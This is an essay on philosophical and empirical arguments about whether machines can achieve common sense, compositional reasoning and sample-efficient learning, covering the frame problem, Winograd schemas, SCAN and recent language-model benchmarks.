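A robot tidying a stranger's living room needs to know that yesterday's newspaper is probably rubbish and that a half-finished jigsaw puzzle is not. Common sense consists of everyday knowledge like this and the ability to pick out the part that matters at the moment. Mitchell likewise argues that vast knowledge of the world is not enough unless one can use it to recognise situations, predict what will happen and decide what to do.

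General AI plainly needs common sense, so the dispute is mostly about the engineering premise, which looked very strong for several decades. In the 1980s companies built "expert systems", programs that applied rules written by specialists. Mitchell explains that these often failed in new situations because the specialists relied on background knowledge without noticing it, and so left it out of the rules. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat gave the example of a program for diagnosing skin diseases that would conclude, from a description of a rusty car, that the car had measles.

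### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified the frame problem in 1969 while using formal logic to describe actions. They wanted to prove that someone who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into a conversation. To complete the proof, they had to assume that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler example with two rules:

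- After someone paints an object a certain colour, it has that colour.
- After someone moves an object to a certain place, it is in that place.

Suppose someone paints a red chair blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. A person would know that the chair in the garden is blue, but rules that state only what each action changes imply only that the chair is in the garden. Moving it might have changed its colour. To rule this out, a programmer can add "frame axioms", which state that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting it does not change its position.

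The problem with frame axioms is their number. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, there are 100,000 pairs of an action and a property. If each action changes two properties, the programmer needs 200 rules for what changes and 99,800 frame axioms for what stays the same.

An obvious remedy is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is some reason to think otherwise. Classical logic does not allow this kind of assumption, because a new fact can never cancel an old conclusion. Sometimes it should. Learning that someone moved the chair into a vat of paint, for instance, should cancel the conclusion that its color stayed the same. Logicians developed systems that allow this, but the early ones had strange consequences. In the "Yale shooting problem" of 1987, someone loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a man. A system that assumes as few unexplained changes as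 possible cannot determine whether the man dies or the gun somehow unloads itself during the wait, since each outcome involves just one change.

A later solution uses one rule for each property. The chair is blue after an action if the action painted it blue, or if it was already blue and the action did not give it another colour. The example then needs 1,000 rules instead of nearly 100,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the logical problem more or less solved. But this solution requires someone to list in advance everything that can change a chair's colour, which is feasible for a small set of actions but not for everyday life.

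### Dennett's robots

Philosophers also use the name "frame problem" for a broader problem than the original. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how a non-magical system can respond to what is relevant when relevance depends on context. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, objects that this is only superficially connected to the original problem. He is right that solving one does not solve the other, but the broader problem matters more for general AI.

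In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the problem of knowing what is relevant with a story about three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out of the room. The robot knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but fails to work out that pulling the wagon out will also bring out the bomb.

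Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The designers then build a third robot, which labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

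The third robot fails because it has to consider each fact to dismiss it. People don't seem to do this. Dennett points out that someone making a turkey sandwich knows that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives and that opening the fridge will not cause a nuclear explosion, but never thinks about either. Yet they would change their plan at once if they learned that the turkey was poisoned. Something in the brain makes the relevant facts available without searching through all the others.

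After an action, many programs update only the facts that the action directly concerns and leave the rest alone, which the AI researcher Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. For example, a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard records only the cup's new position. If there was a spoon in the cup, the robot will be wrong about where the spoon is. People make mistakes like this too, such as locking their keys in the car, but a machine still needs a way to avoid the errors that people rarely make.

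Dennett thought the frame problem was deep and far from solved. He also thought it was "everyone's problem", because any account of how people think has to explain how they know what is relevant. People do this with physical brains, so the problem is poor evidence that no physical system could.

### Can a machine compute relevance?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor was more pessimistic. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that any belief may turn out to bear on any other. A historian, for example, can't know in advance which parts of chemistry will matter, because a chemical test may show that a document is a forgery. Fodor thought of computation as a series of local steps, each depending only on the symbols it operates on. A program would then have to check all its beliefs, which takes too long, or check only some and risk missing the one that matters. Just comparing every pair among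 a million beliefs would take about 500 billion comparisons.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a search engine can look through several billion pages in a fraction of a second and find every one that mentions both bananas and mandolins. The harder problem is how a machine could work out that those two words were worth searching for.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers replied in *On Fodor's Problem* (2003) that Fodor had made the problem look harder than it is by comparing individual thinking to science. Scientists work together, keep written records and may take decades to notice a connection, whereas one person deciding what to do has seconds or minutes and misses a great deal. Fodor answered replies of this kind by saying that something still has to set a rough limit on what to consider. The fact that people make mistakes does not explain why they so often consider the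 right things.

Modern language models acquire such a limit through training. Their basic design, the transformer, uses an operation called attention. As the network processes each fragment of text (a word or part of a word), it gives a weight to every earlier fragment, and those with higher weights have more influence on what it does next. Any part of the text can therefore affect any later part, and no programmer has to write rules about which parts matter. In a text of 10,000 fragments, one round of attention involves about 50 million pairs, which AI chips can process quickly. The network's general knowledge is stored in its numerical settings, so it does not have to search a list of beliefs.

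This undermines Fodor's claim that sensitivity to the whole context must require too much computation. But a network can take everything in a text into account and still give too much weight to the wrong detail, so experiments are needed to find out how well it identifies what is relevant.

### Dreyfus on know-how

Hubert Dreyfus doubted from the 1960s onward that anyone could write common sense down. Marvin Minsky thought a few million facts might be enough. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls thinking that the real problem was knowing which facts were relevant in a given situation, rather than storing them.

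Minsky proposed organising facts into "frames", descriptions of typical situations. A frame for a child's birthday party might include a cake and presents. Dreyfus objected that a program would first have to recognise the situation as a birthday party. If it needed a second frame to do so, it would need a third to choose the second, and so on without end.

*Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998) illustrates the same difficulty with a horse race. Goldenrod growing near the track is normally irrelevant to who will win, but it matters if a jockey is allergic to it. A programmer could add a rule about allergies, but would then need rules about when that rule applies. According to the presentation, Lenat tried to write explicit rules of relevance and failed after writing more than 1,000.

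Dreyfus's own explanation was that common sense is mainly a skill. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart consider how a child learns about liquids. After several years of pouring, splashing and spilling, the child simply knows what to do in many particular cases. This knowledge is hard to state as rules. For example, "Water runs out of a tipped cup" is false if the cup has a lid, the water is frozen, or the cup is nearly empty and tips only slightly. A reader fills in these exceptions using common sense, which the rule was supposed to provide.

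In 1968, Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague, wrote an angry reply to Dreyfus's early work. In The Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he complains that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none existed. The complaint has some force against the argument about endless frames, because the regress stops as soon as a system responds to a situation directly, without consulting a rule. Dreyfus believed that people do this, and a machine could do it too if its responses came from training.

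The Dreyfus brothers largely accepted this. They argued that if common sense is a skill based on whole patterns, programs that manipulate symbols should fail to capture it, and they described neural networks as "again a live option". Hubert Dreyfus later doubted that networks would generalise as people do. Any two situations are alike in countless ways, and he thought a machine would need something like human needs and a human body to treat the same similarities as important that people do. He did not rule out machines altogether, and placed his hopes in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's models of the brain, which he considered compatible with physics.

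His argument was therefore mainly about rule-based machines, and he has been proved right about those. Lenat's Cyc project spent decades collecting millions of hand-written statements of common knowledge but did not achieve general common sense. Language models acquired much more common sense by training on text. His later doubt about neural networks has held up less well. Human writing reflects what people find important, so a network that learns to predict it also learns many of the similarities that people notice, even though the network has no body or needs.

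### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he hoped a machine could pass only if it had common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells its history. In the best-known question, the machine has to say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large". Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer.

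People answer using what they know about how objects fit into containers. Levesque named the test after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair of sentences in 1972. The two versions differ by only a word or two, so a trick such as always choosing the nearest noun will be right for one and wrong for the other. The rules also excluded questions a machine could answer from word associations. For example, a sentence about a racing car passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast would not qualify, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

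People score about 95% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, and guessing gives 50%. Six programs entered the only formal competition, in 2016, and the best got 58% on 60 related questions about pronouns. This was no better than luck, since the best of six random guessers would do as well more than half the time. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that in 2018 a system reached 57.1% on the 285 original sentences, the first score better than chance. The record rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and to 90.1% that November, when a language model called RoBERTa was further trained on about 44,000 similar questions.

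Kocijan and colleagues, including Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped develop the test, consider it beaten but deny that the winning systems showed common sense. In a 2011 email to Davis, Douglas Hofstadter had predicted that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding.

Some of the questions were flawed. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs much more often than trees, so word associations give the answer. Other researchers found 37 such questions in the standard set of 273. But these cannot account for most of the result. A score of 90.1% means about 246 correct answers, so even if RoBERTa got all 37 flawed questions right, it still scored about 89% on the rest.

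Yanai Elazar and colleagues made a more serious criticism in 2021. They argued that the scoring was too lenient, that subtler clues remained in the questions, and that the models had picked up relevant knowledge from their enormous training data. Scores fell considerably when they corrected for these problems. The first two points suggest that the test overstated what the models could do. The third is less damaging, since people also learn about suitcases from experience, although it matters if the training data contained the questions themselves.

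Kocijan and colleagues had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, machines would have to use it too. Language models instead used a substitute that worked well enough for pronouns, but this success was poor evidence that they would succeed at other tasks. The test hardly covered practical crafts, ethics or beliefs about other people's beliefs. The lesson Kocijan and colleagues draw applies to many claims that machines need a particular feature of human thinking.

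They suggested replacing it with broader tasks, such as answering open-ended questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both routinely. If those tasks were a better test of common sense in 2022, machines have since acquired a good deal of it.

### Everyday reasoning in recent models

Older multiple-choice tests of common sense no longer separate people from machines. In HellaSwag, test-takers choose the most sensible continuation of a description of an everyday activity. People score 95.6%, and GPT-4 scored 95.3% in 2023. Researchers have since looked for harder questions, especially ones containing details that seem important but are not.

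In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, about how many kiwis a man picked over three days, the added remark was that five of them were smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. Such remarks lowered the accuracy of o1-preview, then OpenAI's best reasoning model, by 17.5 percentage points, and some smaller models did far worse.

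SimpleBench, which the YouTube channel AI Explained released in 2024, contains more than 200 similar questions. One describes someone putting ice cubes into a frying pan minute by minute while an egg is cooking, and asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end. The answer is zero because the ice melts, but a reader may try to calculate it from the numbers given. Nine people averaged 83.7%, while o1-preview scored 41.7% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% in late 2025. The gap between people and models shrank from 42 points to about 7 in little more than a year, though nine people are too few to measure human performance precisely.

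An even simpler question spread widely in February 2026: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive there to wash my car? The company Opper asked 53 models, and 42 recommended walking. When it asked each model ten times, only five correctly said to drive every time. In a survey it commissioned of 10,000 people, 71.5% said to drive. The best models were more reliable than the average person, but most did much worse.

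The models that got this wrong had the fact that a car wash needs a car, but they gave too much weight to the short distance, which is usually what matters in choosing between walking and driving. They lacked the second part of common sense, picking out the relevant fact. The failure to use the chess library in Mineault and colleagues' experiment was similar.

These questions probably make models look worse at everyday reasoning than they are, because people design such tests around things that models get wrong and tend to share the puzzles that models fail. The ordinary tests that developers publish probably make models look better than they are. Mineault and colleagues examined the 37 tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported for three leading models in late 2025. Only two clearly tested the abilities that AI research has explored least, such as social reasoning and mental flexibility.

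All these results also predate the strongest models of December 2026, so they are better evidence of what kinds of mistakes models make than of how often the newest models make them. The rapid rise in scores is hard to reconcile with the idea that current methods cannot produce common sense, but it does not show that the remaining errors will disappear. Even a rare model error can be harmful if people almost never make it themselves, because nobody thinks to check for it.

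### Is judging relevance a computation at all?

Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argue in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024) that no algorithm could fully capture the ability to judge relevance. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem, with a fixed set of possible inputs and some standard of success. Living things are not given problems in this form. A bacterium or a person must first determine what the problem is, and Jaeger and colleagues argue that this step cannot itself be an algorithm, because no algorithm can be applied until it is done.

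Jaeger and his colleagues trace the ability to recognize what is relevant to the way organisms keep themselves alive. A bacterium must maintain and repair its own body, so some things in its surroundings are good or bad for it. Sugar matters to a bacterium in a way that nothing matters to a computer, which doesn't have to do anything to keep existing. In a related argument from 2022, Jaeger, Andrea Roli and Stuart Kauffman pointed out that nobody can list every possible use of a screwdriver, because new uses depend on new situations and purposes. A program that selects from a fixed list would therefore miss some.

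This account may well explain why organisms care about anything, but its consequences for what machines can do are much less clear. A language model's training task is well defined, but the text it has to predict includes people making sense of badly defined problems. To predict that text well, the model has to reproduce some of their ability. It has no list of the uses of a screwdriver, yet it can suggest using one to open a paint tin or wedge a door, and can adapt its suggestions to a situation that nobody has described before.

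Jaeger and colleagues could answer that the model gets its sense of relevance from the people who wrote the text and the person who asks the question. This is largely true, but it may be enough. A new doctor also learns from other people which symptoms matter, and that doesn't make the doctor's judgement useless. The argument would be stronger if machines did well only where people had already shown what was important.

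People judge relevance imperfectly, as more than a quarter of them did with the car wash, so general AI needs only to judge it as well as they do. A proof that no algorithm can "fully" judge relevance would not rule that out.

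## Combining known parts into new thoughts

Compositionality is the ability to understand and produce new combinations of known parts. For example, someone who knows what screwdrivers and paint tins are can understand a sentence about opening a paint tin with a screwdriver, even if they have never heard it before. Systematicity, a closely related property, means that people who can understand some sentences can also understand others with the same structure. An English speaker who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". A tourist with a phrase book, by contrast, can learn to ask for the station without being able to ask for anything else.

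General AI needs compositionality because the tasks it wasn't prepared for will usually combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways. Researchers disagree about whether neural networks can acquire this ability through training or need it built into their design.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In the 1980s many psychologists became interested in neural networks as models of the mind, an approach known as connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that it could not succeed. Jerry Fodor is the philosopher who doubted that a machine could compute relevance, and Zenon Pylyshyn was a psychologist. Their argument runs as follows:

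1. Human thought is systematic. Nobody can think that John loves Mary but is unable to think that Mary loves John.
2. The explanation is that thoughts have parts, much as sentences have words. Both thoughts contain the same parts, which mean the same in each, and the mind responds to how they are arranged.
3. The states of a neural network do not have parts in this sense. A network can have a unit that stands for one of these thoughts and none that stands for the other.
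4. Therefore, a network either lacks systematic thought or has it only by implementing a system of symbols, much as a computer's circuits implement a program.

Connectionists faced a dilemma. If networks lacked systematic thought, they were bad models of people. If the networks implemented symbols, they described only the hardware, and psychologists could carry on studying the symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn chose systematicity as their starting point because it was hard to deny. Earlier arguments for mental symbols had assumed that people can, in principle, understand infinitely many sentences, and a critic could reply that nobody has ever understood more than a finite number. The argument from systematicity doesn't need that assumption. Fodor and Pylyshyn were even prepared to bet that systematicity extends to animals, so that an animal that can learn to pick a picture of a square larger than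 a triangle can also learn to pick one of a triangle larger than a square. Their claim that words keep constant meanings has exceptions, such as "kicked the bucket", which nobody can understand just from knowing "kick" and "bucket". But they regarded such idioms as unusual and phrases like "brown cow" as normal.

The dilemma matters much less to an engineer than to a psychologist. A network that implements symbols can do whatever a symbolic program can, so it would be a good basis for general AI. The argument is a reason to think general AI is hard to build only if training cannot produce such a network.

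### What connectionists replied

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, rejected the third premise because connectionists had already made many attempts to represent structure in networks. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that the argument makes no exception for networks that implement symbols, so if it worked, it would show that no network could be systematic. But the brain is much like a neural network, and people are systematic.

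Chalmers traced the mistake in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument to their main example, a network with one unit for each idea. In such a network, switching on the units for "John", "loves" and "Mary" produces the same pattern whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. When a network spreads each idea over many units, the pattern for John can depend on whether he loves or is loved.

He had already built a small system of this kind. It used 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their passive counterparts, such as "Michael is loved by John". One network learned to compress each sentence into a pattern across 13 units. A second learned from 75 pairs to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for the passive one, and then converted all 50 remaining sentences correctly. A symbolic program would first extract the separate words, but this network did not. The test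 was easier than it sounds, because the second network had trained on 60% of the possible sentences and the first had learned to encode all 250, including the ones in the test.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that showing a network can be systematic is not enough. They argued that one could also train a network to recognise "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", so a network that recognised both would be systematic only by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on connectionism points out that one can write symbolic programs with the same gap, so neither approach guarantees systematicity. Engineers need a training method that reliably produces systematic networks, not a guarantee that every possible network will be systematic.

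According to the same article, Robert Hadley made the challenge more precise in 1994 by distinguishing weaker and stronger kinds of systematicity. The weakest is recognising new sequences of familiar words, which networks could already do. A stronger kind requires a network to handle "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" was never the subject of a sentence in its training. The strongest also requires the network to get the meaning right.

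### The SCAN experiments

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, gave recurrent networks a test much like Hadley's strongest kind. These networks read a sentence one word at a time and were then the leading method of machine translation. The SCAN tasks consist of 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and a network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turning left and then jumping. "Jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times over.

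Everything depended on how they divided the commands between training and testing:

| Training commands | Test commands | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" by itself, and all commands without it | Combinations that include "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" by itself, and all commands without it | Combinations that include "jump" | 1.2% |

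After training on only 4% of the commands, one network got about 93% of the others right, so the networks were not simply memorising commands. Yet a network that had learned "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" could not carry out "jump twice". It did much better with "turn left" because it had seen the same action in many other commands, such as "walk left".

Nothing in the training showed that "jump" works like "walk", which arguably made the test unfair, so Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump" to the training. With eight of them, the best network scored 38.3% on the rest, and with 32 it scored 88.4%. The network improved gradually, whereas someone who had grasped the rule would apply it to every case at once. Oddly, one network got "jump right and turn left twice" right but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left".

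The problem also appeared in translation. Lake and Baroni trained a network on 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" with an invented French equivalent. It then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy", though it got all eight right when the familiar word "tired" replaced "daxy".

Over the next two years researchers questioned the test and tried other designs. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, and proposes the reverse task of recovering the command from the actions. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tests new arrangements of words that the network has already seen in combination, and again finds that networks generalise a good deal but not systematically. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network that handles grammar and meaning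 separately and did much better with "jump". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, also improved, although their errors were not systematic. At this point the evidence favoured the critics, because ordinary networks failed to generalise systematically and the best remedy seemed to be a special design.

### Practice at combining

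Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training instead. They trained a small standard transformer on 100,000 short tasks, each with its own invented language. In every task, the network was given up to 14 examples and had to interpret new instructions. The words changed meaning from task to task, so the network could not rely on memorised meanings and had to learn how to work them out and combine them.

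Lake and Baroni then gave the network and 25 people the same unfamiliar language. In one version, "dax" meant a red circle and "wif" a green one. "Fep" meant showing the previous circle three times, so "dax fep" meant red, red, red. "Wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green, and "kiki" swapped what came before it with what came after. People saw 14 examples and answered 10 questions, some needing longer answers than any of the examples.

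| | All questions | Questions with longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.7% | 72.5% |
| Network, choosing among likely answers at random | 82.4% | 77.8% |

These figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs, which got everything right when it gave only its best answers. The average run got 92.9% right. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating every word into exactly one circle. Lake and Baroni had mixed such mistakes into the training answers at roughly the human rate, which makes the similarity less remarkable. In supplementary tests, which provide better evidence, they gave the network 26 rules that had not occurred in training, and it applied them correctly more than 99% of the time.

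The same approach worked on the "jump" combinations in SCAN. A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of them wrong, while one trained on a series of changing tasks got 0.22% wrong. For those tasks, Lake and Baroni swapped the meanings of words of the same type, which gave the network a strong hint that "jump" behaves like "walk". However, the network still failed every command in the test of longer sequences.

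Other researchers have extended the method beyond language. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a network that learned to handle new pairings of colours and animals after training on many related tasks. In *Compositional-ARC* (2025), a small network trained in this way combined geometric changes, such as moving and rotating a shape, that it had seen only separately.

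None of this shows that a language model acquires the ability from ordinary text. Lake and Baroni also tried GPT-4 on their invented language, and it got 58% right at best. When they put the examples in random order instead of shortest first, its score fell to 14%. Yet an older OpenAI model had already done much better on SCAN. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues showed it how to break a command into shorter ones and build up the answer. With only 14 examples it scored at least 99%, even on the longer sequences, compared with 16% when they just told it to reason step by step. The model could evidently combine the parts, but it did not reliably use a method that drew on this ability.

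### Long chains of steps

Failing on long combinations does not show that a person or a machine lacks the rule. People can hardly follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although each step in building it follows ordinary grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory, and noted that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested language models on puzzles that could be made steadily longer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so ten disks take at least 1,023. The models solved short versions, but their accuracy fell to zero on longer ones, even when the researchers supplied the procedure.

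A small error rate could produce much of this collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, has a 36% chance of completing 1,023 moves without a mistake. At 99% per move, the chance is about one in 29,000. People would also make mistakes over a thousand moves, but would usually notice and correct them.

Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues found a substitute for this kind of reliability. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they had a language model choose one move at a time and took a vote among several attempts at each move. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. But the researchers divided the puzzle into these small steps themselves, and there is no similarly obvious way to divide a task like organising a conference.

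### Models of cause and effect

People also combine what they know into models of how things work, which they use to explain events and predict the effects of their actions. Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) that machines need such models and that recognising patterns is not enough. In one of their examples, a network that captioned photographs described an airliner in the middle of a crash as a plane parked at an airport.

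AI Impacts lists this claim alongside a more mathematical one by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning* (2018), Pearl divided questions about causes into three levels. Association concerns what one observation suggests about another, intervention concerns what would happen if somebody did something, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened if things had gone differently. In general, data from one level are not enough to answer questions at a higher one.

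Suppose two lamps are each on half the time, and 90% of the time they are either both on or both off. The first lamp may control the second, or the second may control the first. Someone who only watches will see the same pattern in either case, so they cannot tell what would happen if they forced the first lamp on. If the first lamp controls the second, the second would be on 90% of the time. If the second controls the first, the second would still be on only 50% of the time.

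Pearl concluded that systems that only fit patterns to data could not be the basis of human-level AI. His mathematics is correct, but the conclusion does not follow for language models, because text contains much more than passive observations, including reports of experiments, explanations of how machines work and arguments about what would have happened otherwise. A model can also learn how to investigate. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023) that networks trained only on records of an expert's experiments could then experiment successfully with new variables.

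Early tests of causal reasoning in language models gave mixed results. Emre Kıçıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 97% accurate at identifying which of two things causes the other, such as altitude and temperature. However, its training data could have contained the answers. To rule this out, Zhijing Jin and colleagues ran a test the same year that described correlations between variables with names like A and B and asked what those correlations implied about causes. None of the 17 models they tested did much better than chance. Further training raised the scores, but they dropped again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

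By 2025 some models reasoned about causes at least as well as people in simple cases. For example, if the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on should make rain seem less likely. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), Hanna Dettki and colleagues tested whether models make this kind of inference. GPT-4o and a Claude model did, while GPT-3.5 and a Gemini model did not.

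ARC-AGI-3 tests intervention more directly, because a system can discover the rules of each environment only by acting and seeing what changes. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on it are hard to reconcile with the claim that such models cannot learn causes. But the environments are much tidier than the real world, where finding out whether a drug works, for example, also requires allowing for chance and for differences between the patients who take it and those who don't.

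### Reasoning by analogy

An analogy transfers a pattern of relations from one set of things to another. Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that GPT-3 matched university students on most of their analogy problems. The result was surprising, and critics suspected that familiar material had helped GPT-3. One type of problem used strings of letters. If a b c d changes to a b c e, the natural answer for i j k l is i j k m.

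In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested people and GPT models on letter analogies that used altered alphabets. If e and m trade places, for instance, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet changes a b c d to a b c m, and i j k l to i j k e. People still did well, while the GPT models did markedly worse. In a follow-up study, the models also did worse when the blank in a grid of numbers was moved from its usual corner. When the models chose which of two stories was analogous to a third, their answers depended on the order of the options, which made no such difference to people.

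Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered alphabets tested counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to track each letter's position in an unfamiliar order. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to find the positions, it did about as well as people. This is good evidence that the models could work out the analogy but failed at finding the positions. However, the models still did poorly without the code, and the result does not explain why the order of the options should matter.

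GPT-3 had a different weakness in the original study. Webb and his colleagues asked it how to move gumballs from one bowl to another with a few household objects, a problem they expected it to solve by analogy with a story. It proposed elaborate contraptions that would not have worked. The difficulty may have been in understanding physical objects, which general AI would also need to do.

### Special design or ordinary training

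Researchers have since found something like symbols inside networks that nobody designed to have them. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B, a language model from Meta, continues abstract patterns. Suppose it reads "la ti la, bo ga bo, fe mi" and has to supply the next syllable. They found three stages, each carried out by attention heads, the parts of a transformer that perform attention:

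1. Early heads replace the syllables with abstract variables, so that each group becomes A B A.
2. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of variables and predict that A comes next.
3. Late heads look up what A stands for in the current group, and the model answers "fe".

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports heads of the first kind in a model that the researchers trained themselves, so the mechanism is not unique to Llama. They identified three such heads by copying the heads' activity from a text with one pattern into a text with another and checking whether the model's behaviour changed as it would if the activity stood for an abstract symbol.

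*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of such research, suggests that these findings help reconcile the two sides of the old debate. Fodor and Pylyshyn seem to have been partly right, because networks rely on something like symbols for at least some abstract reasoning. They could reply that Llama merely implements a symbolic system. But if training can produce that implementation, the need for symbols doesn't show that engineers must build them in. The evidence so far comes from simple patterns, and a model may use other methods for harder reasoning.

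More training may not help unless it is of the right kind. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that the accuracy of image-recognition networks fell by 27% to 95% when familiar properties appeared in unfamiliar combinations. More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem, but a greater variety of combinations helped. Larger networks are not always better either. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments in which language models were given further training in translating sentences into formal code. On new kinds of sentence, larger models did no better than smaller ones, or even did worse. Performance did improve with size when the models learned from examples in the prompt instead, but smaller models with the further training still did better.

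Some features of the transformer's design, such as attention, probably make composition easier to learn. But engineers did not have to write rules for combining words, and the same design failed on "jump" after one kind of training and succeeded after another.

A design made for combining parts could still be more efficient. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program that has no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that usually combine two or more hidden rules, it solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles for about $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural network that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. General-purpose language models had passed 50% on ARC-AGI-2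 by the end of 2025, but they cost dollars per puzzle.

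## Learning from little experience

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People seem to be far more sample-efficient than machines. Language models, for example, learned to combine words by training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. General AI would need to be highly sample-efficient because some tasks come with very few examples. A nurse who moves to a new ward has to learn its routines in days, and nobody has recordings of ten thousand earlier shifts to train a machine on.

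### How many words a child hears

According to *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023), a child in a talkative home hears up to about a million words a month, while one who hears little speech may get only 100,000. The paper also estimates that a 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week might have taken in 400 million words in total.

| Learner | Words or tokens | Compared with a five-year-old in a talkative home |
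|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 0.1 times |
| Five-year-old in a talkative home | 60 million | 1 |
| Well-read 20-year-old | 400 million | 7 times |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 500 billion | 8,000 times |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 1 trillion | 17,000 times |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | 36 trillion | 600,000 times |

The figures for language models are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, a difference too small to matter here. According to *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that person would encounter about 1.1 trillion words in that time.

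These ratios compare amounts of text but don't measure efficiency, because the learners end up with different skills. A language model can explain contract law and write in dozens of languages, which no five-year-old can do. Developers train models on trillions of words because more text keeps improving them, but learning grammar may require only a small part of that text. Measuring sample efficiency requires choosing a skill and finding out how much text a machine needs to acquire it.

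### The BabyLM challenge

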